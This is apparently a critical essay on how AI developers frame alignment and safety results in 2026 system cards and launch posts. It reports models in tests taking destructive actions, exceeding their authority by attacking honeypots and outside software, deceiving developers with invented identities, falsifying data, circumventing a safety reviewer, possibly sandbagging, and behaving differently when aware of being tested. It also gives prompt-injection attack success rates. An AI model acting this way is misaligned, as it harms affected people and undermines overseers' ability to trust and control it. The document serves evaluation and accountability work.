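In the card's executive summary, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview, without mentioning the AISI result. About 95 pages later, in the key findings of the alignment chapter, it mentioned the result and wrote that Mythos 5 "more readily" continues such behaviour, which it didn't consider "fully novel or actively dangerous". AISI had called the rate "significantly higher" and the increase noteworthy.

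The summary also says that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still" take reckless or destructive actions. Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8, but "still" suggests that nothing had changed. To test this, Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point, and had different models continue. Models tend to repeat their own mistakes, so Anthropic used sessions from several Claude versions and averaged the results. Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview, and its destructive actions had wider effects than those of either earlier model, such as changes to shared databases. Such behaviour occurred in only 1–2% of sessions, even though Anthropic had chosen the sessions to provoke it.

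"Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" fairly summarises Anthropic's main behavioural audit, which had about 2,900 investigations per model, but not the card's alignment evidence as a whole. The AISI result and the test of destructive actions both showed Mythos 5 doing worse.

Anthropic tried to catch misleading statements before publication by giving Mythos Preview access to many of its internal chat channels and asking whether a near-final draft of the alignment chapter misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos Preview replied that every substantive concern it had found was in the draft. It added that Anthropic had expected some of the regressions to result from decisions to improve the model in other ways, and that the draft didn't explain those decisions. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly too warm.

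A review by the developer's own model isn't independent, but this one supports the view that the problem was emphasis, since the evidence CAISS complains about was in the card. The review also points to an omission that CAISS's summary doesn't mention. A customer would like to know what Anthropic gained in exchange for the regressions.

### The most robust model, except in a browser

In the chapter on agents, Anthropic wrote that "the Mythos models are our most resilient models against prompt injection to date". It also called Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, its most robust generally available model. The results below are for the models with extended thinking. The first row gives the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and the other rows give the share of attempts that succeeded.

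| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 100 attempts | 9.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Adaptive attacks, coding | 7.03% | 0.0% | 0.45% |
| Adaptive attacks, computer use | 7.14% | 0.43% | 0.82% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 5.9% | 29.7% |
| Browser, safeguards then in use | 0.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Browser, updated safeguards | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |

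The plural "Mythos models" hides a regression from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did worse in all three settings where the attackers could adapt. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded five times as often against it as against Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did better only on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, a test on which Claude models had been near the best possible score for several releases. Anthropic warns again in this card against relying on fixed attacks.

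Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so the claim about Fable 5 depends mainly on the comparison with Opus 4.8. The underlying model was clearly better than Opus 4.8 at coding and computer use. But with the browser safeguards in use at the time, attacks on it succeeded 13 times as often. They succeeded at least once in 25 of 129 scenarios, compared with five for Opus 4.8. That gap is too large to put down to chance, so the claim was false for a customer who wanted an agent to browse the web.

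In the executive summary, Anthropic described the model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, cited the coding and computer-use tests, and highlighted the record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. The summary left out the browser test, which had the worst result of the four. Anthropic disclosed the browser regression in the chapter itself and developed updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test. CAISS's criticism is right if the baseline is Mythos Preview, but it would be wrong about coding if the baseline were Opus 4.8.

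In the same chapter, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 complied "slightly more frequently" with malicious coding requests than Opus 4.8 did. The refusal rate fell from 95.24% to 90.25%, so the share of malicious requests that the model didn't refuse roughly doubled. "Slightly" is defensible because the test has only 61 malicious prompts, and the change is equivalent to about three of them. Mythos 5 also completed 99.64% of the legitimate requests, up from 94.84%, so at least some of the change was a trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

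### A regression repaired on one website

CAISS's complaint about quiet reporting is weaker for self-harm, because Anthropic mentioned the regression in the executive summary. Anthropic said that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. The card has these results for long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Appropriate responses, API without a system prompt | Appropriate responses, claude.ai |
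|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |

A person using Fable 5 on claude.ai would get better responses than from any of the older models listed, but a company that builds a chatbot through the API without adding its own safeguards would get some of the worst. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards, though one that reads only the summary might not realise it needs them.

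The margins of error are 14 points, so the test probably used about 50 conversations, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 is less likely to be. Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which makes a real decline more likely. They found that the new system prompt was less effective against one serious fault, treating self-harm as a valid way to cope. Apart from that fault, "largely dealt with" is accurate for claude.ai.

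### What else CAISS found

CAISS also criticised a safeguard, hidden from users, that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to an older Opus model.

CAISS's judgement of Anthropic was mixed. It concluded that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify the results, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination (when a model trains on questions later used to test it). Yet Simula credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination and competitors than OpenAI or Google did in the cards that CAISS reviewed. Comparing developers' reputations is therefore awkward, because a company that publishes its bad results gives critics more to quote than one that doesn't run the test.

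According to CAISS, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation contains comparable regressions, and the pattern extends across frontier developers. OpenAI's published scores partly support the first claim. GPT-5.5 resisted attacks through connectors less well than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI attributed the model's apparent regression on hateful content to permitted translations. Two developers are too few to establish an industry-wide pattern, although Google had also reported a regression a year earlier.

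### Gemini's changes without levels

In the spring of 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automated safety tests, by 4.1% on replies to text and 9.6% on replies to images. TechCrunch drew attention to the results in May. Google attributed the declines partly to false positives, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when users explicitly asked for it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, objected that Google had given too little detail about the violations for outsiders to judge how serious they were.

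Google deserves some credit for publishing a bad result. But it didn't publish a failure rate for either model, so readers can't tell how bad the result was. The table shows what a 9.6% regression could mean for three invented starting points.

| Old failure rate | New rate if 9.6 means percentage points | New rate if 9.6% is a relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19.6% | 11.0% |
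| 40% | 49.6% | 43.8% |

The change could be a tenfold increase in failures or too small for any customer to notice. Specifying the kind of percentage would rule out one column, but the reader would still not know which row applies.

Reading every card in a series wouldn't help either. If *p*₀ is the first model's failure rate and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the changes in percentage points, the rate after *n* releases is

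*p*ₙ = *p*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

This calculation is useless without *p*₀, even if the test never changes. Without it, a reader can get only a lower bound on *p*₀. If a developer reports that failures fell by ten percentage points, the older model must have failed at least 10% of the time.

For the same reason, these figures can't support a comparison with rivals. The practice continued after the criticism, as Google also gave only relative improvements when it called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet.

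### Two reports on political bias

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias, five weeks apart. They chose different baselines.

OpenAI's October report covered about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded in a politically charged way. A grader looked for five faults, such as presenting one side of an issue or expressing a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than its earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias.

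The 30% figure compares GPT-5 with its predecessors. That is an ordinary and reasonable comparison to publish, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was more or less biased than Claude, Gemini or Grok. The 0.01% figure is easier to misread because it is a share of all replies, and most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, homework and code. If one reply in 100 concerned politics and 0.01% of all replies were biased, that would mean 1% of the political replies were biased. A reader who cares about political neutrality needs the rate among political replies.

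In a November report, Anthropic compared Claude with its rivals using 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request from opposing political viewpoints. A Claude model graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

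The scores support Anthropic's description of Claude as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and similar to the other two models. However, Anthropic ran Claude with the claude.ai system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system prompt. Part of Claude's five- or six-point lead over GPT-5 may come from that prompt. The report also did not establish whether Claude had become more or less biased over time.

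The two reports are consistent, since GPT-5 could be 30% less biased than its predecessors and still be more biased than Claude. But nobody can combine their results into one ranking, because the tests define bias differently. OpenAI's grader checks a single reply for bias, while Anthropic's checks for a difference between two replies.

By June 2026, Anthropic was using the same 1,350 pairs to compare its own models. The Fable 5 card, which includes only Claude models, reports that Fable 5 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.8. It also reports that Fable 5 refused more often than other recent Claude models, mainly when users asked for one-sided essays or for the model's own opinion. In most of these cases, Fable 5 held back on both sides of the pair, which doesn't lower an even-handedness score, so the refusal rate should be reported alongside it.

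### The launches of late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The next day, the trade publication SecurityWeek published *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The article's description attributes the claim about escapes to Anthropic and adds that the lower tendency to escape was "in controlled tests", but the headline omits both the attribution and the condition. The headline also gives no baseline. In its launch post, Anthropic does give a baseline for speed, saying that the new models produce text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

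The missing condition matters more than usual for Mythos 5.2 because awareness of being tested seemed to shape its choices more often than those of the three earlier models in Anthropic's comparison. cheema argues that even Anthropic's figures for this are hard to interpret because the wording is confusing and the disclosure is incomplete. This doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 escapes more often outside tests, but "fewer sandbox escapes" remains a claim about tests until someone measures how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

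Threshold claims can also mislead when the threshold is vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached its higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that such decisions depend on "vibes" and asked what result would have crossed the threshold. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' biology work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The time estimates show a large increase over the earlier model, and the feasibility scores suggest that the absolute level is still low, but neither shows how close the model is to the threshold.

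Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision on one of its autonomy thresholds. He cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with its predecessor can't settle that disagreement, because the question is whether the speed-up is already too large.

The other developers could choose a convenient baseline from Gray Swan's cheating results just as easily. Even xAI could truthfully advertise that Grok 4.7 cheats less than a Google model.

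### When "low" meant two different things

A summary can also make a model look worse than the developer meant. When Anthropic released the Mythos 5 card on 9 June 2026, the executive summary described alignment risk as "low", but the relevant chapter described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary to match the chapter on 25 June.

In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm for Mythos 5.1 to "low rather than very low", writing that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Without the words "rather than very low", a reader who had kept the first version of the June card would see "low" in both summaries and conclude that nothing had changed.

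AISI had disclosed one such incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the safeguards against hacking disabled. In nine of 43 runs (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary users of Fable 5, who had the safeguards, and it can't show a regression without results for an older model. It is still good evidence that "very low" was too confident.

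### A comparison done well

CAISS quoted the best comparison in the Mythos 5 card without its condition. For that comparison, AISI re-ran all its tests on the release versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, with the same reasoning setting for every model. Anthropic printed the rates for all four models, including the unflattering 14%, together with AISI's reasons for concern and its doubts about how far the result applies to real use.

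AISI also reported an improvement. Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 18.1% for the older models. Mythos 5 never mentioned being in a test during the ordinary tasks, but AISI warned against taking much reassurance from this. When asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, more often than any of the older models. The comparison is imperfect because AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 against finished versions of the older models.

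Anthropic put its comparison with rivals in a separate section and left the testing to AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs, which now maintains the Petri auditing tool. They used 173 scenarios, with Claude and GPT models playing the users and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. Anthropic warned that simulated tools made it difficult to create realistic scenarios. It concluded that, on nearly all six measures, Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for first place among publicly accessible models. In the key findings, Anthropic described this result as "field-leading" and didn't mention the tie.

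## A worked reading of the GPT-6 Astra launch claims

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its alignment in three ways. The first two descriptions are in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the third is in the system card.

| Claim | Kind of comparison | Models Astra has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Peer and self | Every other model |
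| "our most aligned model" | Self | Every other OpenAI model |
| "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Self | One predecessor |

Each claim implies the ones below it in the table, but evidence for a lower claim isn't enough to support a higher one. Most customers will see the first claim, because it opens the announcement, but the system card's summary doesn't repeat it.

OpenAI had already made the second claim two days before the launch, when it wrote that Astra was far more likely than Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, "making it our most aligned model to date". The conclusion follows only if no earlier OpenAI model was better aligned than Sol. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, considers Astra significantly better aligned than Sol but agreed that beating Sol is a very low bar.

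### The six alignment results

The announcement has a table of six alignment results. All are failure rates, so lower is better, except for the one on impossible hacking tasks.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 18.3% | 11.5% |
| The same, with Auto-review | 1.8% | 4.3% | – | – | – |
| Circumvention | 0.00% | 0.29% | – | – | – |
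| Honeypot | 0.0% | 48.2% | – | – | – |
| Impossible hacking tasks | 100.0% | – | – | – | – |
| Hallucination | 4.2% | 12.2% | – | – | – |

Only the first row includes rivals, and all of them are Claude models. Four rows compare Astra with Sol alone. The row on impossible hacking tasks gives a score only for Astra, so it can't support any of the three claims. OpenAI doesn't explain that score, which is presumably the share of tasks on which Astra stayed within its assignment.

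The original table also has a column for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but all six rows are blank. OpenAI reports Gemini's scores on eight other tests in the announcement, including coding and health questions. The missing scores probably wouldn't have shown Gemini to be a strong rival, since it later had the worst cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. But the claim is about the whole world, and the table has no results for Google and no columns for xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers.

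The hallucination row covers misleading statements that a model makes about its own abilities, such as which tools it can use. A reader could easily mistake it for a test of general factual accuracy.

The circumvention row concerns Auto-review, the safety reviewer in the blocked-command test described earlier. According to OpenAI's card, Sol tried to get round a block in 5% of runs, but most of these attempts only retried a similar command. Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's set-up in 0.3% of runs. The announcement's figure of 0.29% therefore seems to count only the more serious behaviour. In this row, the announcement makes Sol look better than the card does.

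### Astra against three Claude models

The computer-use test seems to be a version of OpenAI's simulated-workplace test described earlier. Its instructions are ambiguous, some resources look alike, and the permissions are complicated, but every task has a safe solution.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed about four times as often as Astra, and Claude Opus 5 nearly five times as often. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI ran every model in a generic harness based on both companies' standard computer-use tools and turned off the extra protections that its own users normally have.

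A footnote gives the limits of the comparison. The harness is a simpler research set-up than Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and can produce different error rates. The computer tools and provider-side safeguards still differ between developers. Fable 5.1 comes with filters, for example, so its 9.5% may measure the model and its filters together. If so, the score depends on how OpenAI counted blocked requests.

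OpenAI is more specific about this problem for some of the capability tests. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a health question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5. For two other tests, it used scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. The footnote on the computer-use test doesn't explain what happened to blocked requests.

OpenAI also wrote the tasks and trained Astra to take care with consequential actions. That training is a good way to make a model safer, but the test probably still fits OpenAI's idea of careful behaviour better than Anthropic's. Even the ranking of the Claude models depends on the test. OpenAI found fewer failures for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5, while Anthropic's behavioural audit ranked the same underlying model slightly behind Opus 5. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things, but this also means that a model's rank on the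 computer-use test is a poor guide to its rank on alignment in general.

Some outside evidence favours Astra. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, by the software security company Endor Labs, reports no confirmed cases of cheating by Astra in the company's coding test, compared with one by Sol, 17 by Fable 5.1 and 38 by Opus 5. Each developer's models ran in that developer's own harness, so the results reflect the model and harness together.

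These figures support a peer comparison but not a self comparison, because a drop from one case to none is too small to show an improvement. Sol was the worst of the five models on OpenAI's computer-use test but almost the best of the four on Endor Labs' cheating test.

### Nine times better, or less than three

OpenAI published results for misaligned outcomes in computer-use tasks under four set-ups, two in the announcement and two in the card.

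| Set-up | Sol | Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, generic harness, no extra protections | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 | 19.6 points |
| Card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 | 15.4 points |
| Card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 | 5.0 points |
| Announcement, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 | 2.5 points |

In the first two rows, Sol did worse in the announcement's set-up than in the card's, while Astra did better. The set-up might not explain the whole change, because the tasks may not be identical, though their descriptions in the two documents match closely.

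The second and third rows can be compared more directly because both come from the same table in the card. The confirmation policy removed 57% of Sol's failures but only 12% of Astra's, and Astra had fewer mistakes left for the policy to prevent.

A customer deciding whether to upgrade should use the third row, because OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. On tasks this difficult, Astra would cause five fewer unwanted outcomes per 100 than Sol. The ninefold improvement is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know how the models behave without help. OpenAI says Codex users never encounter the set-up without confirmations.

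Astra did better in every set-up, and it failed less often without the policy (3.4%) than Sol did with it (8.0%). A new model that beats its predecessor despite having fewer protections has almost certainly improved on the behaviour the test measures.

The choice of predecessor matters too. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol that behaved better on these tasks. The rates below all come from tests with the confirmation policy.

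| Outcome | Sol | Terra | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 8.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

A rate for one kind of outcome can be higher than the overall rate, presumably because it covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur. Data exfiltration means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. Astra's exfiltration rate was half of Sol's but close to Terra's, and the policy didn't reduce it (Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy).

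Most of Astra's advantage over Terra comes from sending fewer unauthorised messages. A company that uses Terra and worries mainly about leaks would gain almost nothing on this measure by switching to Astra, but one that uses Sol would gain a lot.

### Claude leads on prompt injection

The system card includes one outside test of Astra and rival models that isn't among the announcement's alignment results. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections from its 2026 competitions on Astra. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

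That is a large improvement, and it supports OpenAI's statement in the card that Astra is its most robust model yet against prompt injection. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether Sol was tested the same way, so part of the gain might come from the safeguards.

The chart also shows Claude models, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Fable 5.1 was roughly ten times as resistant as Astra. Anthropic's card had given attack success rates of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5, also with 15 attempts and apparently on the same benchmark. If the benchmark is the same, even Anthropic's older model did better than Astra.

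Whether this counts against "the world's most aligned model" depends on what the phrase includes. OpenAI treats prompt injection as a matter of robustness rather than alignment, which is a common and reasonable distinction. But a customer who hears "most aligned" may expect an agent that outsiders can't easily turn against its user, and Claude does better on that property in the card's own evidence.

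OpenAI's internal prompt injection test shows a much bigger gain than Gray Swan's. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became 18 times rarer, compared with about three times on Gray Swan's benchmark. The number of attempts explains little of the difference. If every attempt had the same chance of working, Gray Swan's figures would imply success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a ratio of 3.5.

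A more likely explanation is that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, generated both the attacks used in Astra's training and the internal test. Gray Swan's figure is therefore the better estimate of how well Astra would resist attackers it hasn't trained against.

### From about half to zero

The announcement gives most prominence to the honeypot test, which is based on the Hugging Face incident. In an extremely difficult hacking exercise, a model has to capture a flag, a piece of secret data, from an assigned target. OpenAI hides a second copy of the flag in nearby equipment that is easier to break into but outside the assignment. Astra never attacked that equipment.

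OpenAI has published four rates for Sol. The first, in the post two days before the launch, was 56%. The announcement gives 48%, and the card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. On 22 September, OpenAI added a slightly updated version of the test to the card, in which Sol attacked the honeypot 59.6% of the time and succeeded 53.0% of the time.

The documents don't explain why these figures differ. The announcement's lower rate could reflect a different reasoning setting, because a note there describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". For a failure rate, that could mean either the best result or the worst. The documents also variously describe the failure as attempting to access the honeypot, mounting a substantial attack on it and going beyond the authorised target, which may not be the same behaviour. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison, since Astra's rate was zero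 each time, but a writer who quotes one of Sol's rates should give its source.

Chance can't explain the result either. OpenAI reports that Astra showed another behaviour in 0.2% of runs on this test, which would require at least 400 runs. If Astra's true attack rate were above about 0.75%, 400 runs without an attack would be unlikely.

Sol is a particularly weak baseline for this test. Its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna attacked the honeypot in 19.7% of runs, a third as often as Sol in the same version. A drop from 20% to zero is still an improvement, but it would have made a less dramatic announcement than a drop from 48% to zero. Luna's lower rate may also partly reflect weaker hacking skills.

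AISI got a less comforting result in a similar situation. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and first made useful contributions to gain their trust.

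When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only two of 500 runs. Astra therefore seems to be much better at obeying a stated rule than at inferring an unstated one, although it inferred one correctly every time in OpenAI's honeypot test. Astra often noted that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI didn't know how much this affected its behaviour. The findings in the card show that Astra's perfect score on the honeypot doesn't extend to every hacking exercise, but not whether Astra is better or worse than other models, because they include no rate for Sol or Claude.

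### Half as many serious flags

The most realistic comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the simulation with old coding tasks that OpenAI later repeated for GPT-6 Sol. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance, and assuming the two models' flags were unrelated, the reduction could be between about 30% and 69%.

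Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more common. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks in which either model mentioned this left a reduction of about 57%, so openly expressed awareness of testing doesn't account for the gain. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the company's monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour.

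Some safety results got worse. In OpenAI's test of cybersecurity requests from ordinary chats, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. In its biology test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Both rates are low, and neither test is mainly about alignment, but the increases are a reason not to read "better aligned" as "safer in every respect".

### What the critics objected to

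Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI drawing a general conclusion about alignment from test scores. The card's evidence is that Astra scored better than Sol and received fewer flags, and Mowshowitz would have preferred OpenAI to say only that. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI couldn't know whether Astra was more aligned than Fable 5.1, because it couldn't have run the necessary tests on Anthropic's model. OpenAI did run one such test, but Mowshowitz is right about nearly all the others, especially those based on OpenAI staff's coding tasks.

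The website Transformer went further and called both the claim and the release irresponsible. It acknowledged that the card contains extensive evidence that Astra improves on earlier models, but it considered the most important part of that evidence questionable, and it quoted Williams as being very worried that Astra deliberately underperforms on some safety-related tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, doubted that the results showed a change in Astra's underlying motives. Greenblatt found it discouraging that particular kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero, and suspected OpenAI of "papering over specific problems". If training punishes the misbehaviour that developers detect, a model may learn to avoid detectable misbehaviour and little else.

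Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion from the honeypot. Astra stopped misbehaving exactly where it was almost certain to get caught, which is also how a model would behave if it misbehaved only when it could get away with it. Another commentator, Isaac King, replied that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news. Mowshowitz answered that a fall of 50% to 75%, in line with the other tests, would have been good news.

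The other results allow a rough check of this argument.

| Test | Sol | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| Working around warnings, such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The biggest reductions are in artificial situations with an obvious wrong answer, and the smallest is in the most realistic test. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if a model had become better at recognising clear violations and still struggled with ambiguous ones. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the pattern is a good reason to treat the 53% as more informative about ordinary use than the two zeros.

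Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was the most cautious about its own results. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100, a difference too large for any statistical adjustment to remove.

However, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this, and having had only three days for its work, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo couldn't say how often Sol mentioned being in a test, because it hadn't had access to Sol's reasoning. Readers can therefore compare Astra with Sol on misbehaviour, but with GPT-5.5 on awareness of the test.

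These objections count more against the idea that Astra has good motives than against the claim that it behaves better than Sol in practice. Greenblatt himself guessed that Astra is more aligned than Sol, even though it games alignment tests more often. Mowshowitz also considered Astra much better than Sol for everyday work.

### The clarifications of 9 September

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card's chapter on alignment. It added the statements, mentioned earlier, that two of the tests were newer than Astra's training and that no training exercises copied the honeypot. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, conceded that the company should have explained the source of the improvements more clearly. He said they came from general methods developed long before the Hugging Face incident.

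This answers the crudest version of Greenblatt's objection, that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test, but not the broader one about what developers can detect.

OpenAI also added limitations. The honeypot test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, so a rate of zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". Elsewhere in the chapter, OpenAI clarified that it had measured only the reasoning about graders and monitors that the models wrote down. It also removed a chart it thought might confuse readers.

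The change is visible in the card's summary. The original version is still available as a separate page, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), where the paragraph on alignment gives only favourable results. The revised paragraph ends by directing readers to the limitations, including those caused by evaluation awareness. Both versions of the paragraph open with the same claim, "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

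On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health tests because of a mistake in the test settings, and published the updated versions of five alignment tests. OpenAI had originally written that Sol failed one of these, the test with the missing search tool, ten times as often as Astra. The later figures of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra imply a ratio of nearly 50. Anyone who quotes the card should therefore give the date of the version.

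### A verdict on each claim

**"Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol"** has good support as a claim about behaviour. Astra did better on every alignment test in the announcement that included Sol, and it kept its advantage on computer-use tasks whenever the set-up was changed. It also did much better in Apollo's test and received about half as many serious flags in realistic coding work. The size of the improvement is uncertain, and for a customer using the default settings it is much smaller than in the headline figures. The evidence doesn't show why Astra behaves better, or whether it would still do so when it is sure nobody is watching.

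**"Our most aligned model"** is plausible but goes beyond the published evidence. Astra beat all three GPT-5.6 models overall on the workplace tasks, and both Sol and Luna on the honeypot. But the announcement's alignment table has no OpenAI model older than GPT-5.6. Greenblatt guesses that misalignment in OpenAI's models has been increasing over time. If so, an older, less capable model might be better aligned than Astra. OpenAI could largely settle the question by running GPT-5.5 and a few earlier models on the same tests.

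**"The world's most intelligent and aligned model"** doesn't have enough support for the word "aligned". Only one of OpenAI's six alignment results compares Astra with rivals, and it uses OpenAI's own test and models from a single competitor. Endor Labs' figures on cheating also favor Astra, but they don't cover any other competitor either. The evidence would support a claim that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than three named Claude models on OpenAI's computer-use test, which was run without the protections that users normally have.

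## How to report the two comparisons separately

OpenAI already had the results for a narrower claim about Astra, but none of the main reporting rules required it to make one. Several standards and laws now cover what developers publish about a new model. Most are meant to reveal dangerous capabilities, and they contain little about comparing one model with another.

### What the reporting rules require

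*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the published standards. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer has to state which version it tested, which safeguards were active, how many questions it used and how uncertain the scores are. If it used only part of a test, it has to explain how it chose that part.

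STREAM also requires a baseline, preferably the performance of human experts. A developer without one must explain why and provide "some other means of interpreting the significance of model performance results". This could be expert opinion on what score would be worrying or, for a model behind the frontier, the scores of a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a worrying absolute level of capability can be missed because the comparison models keep getting more capable. A developer could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria without revealing whether its new model is safer than its predecessor or any rival.

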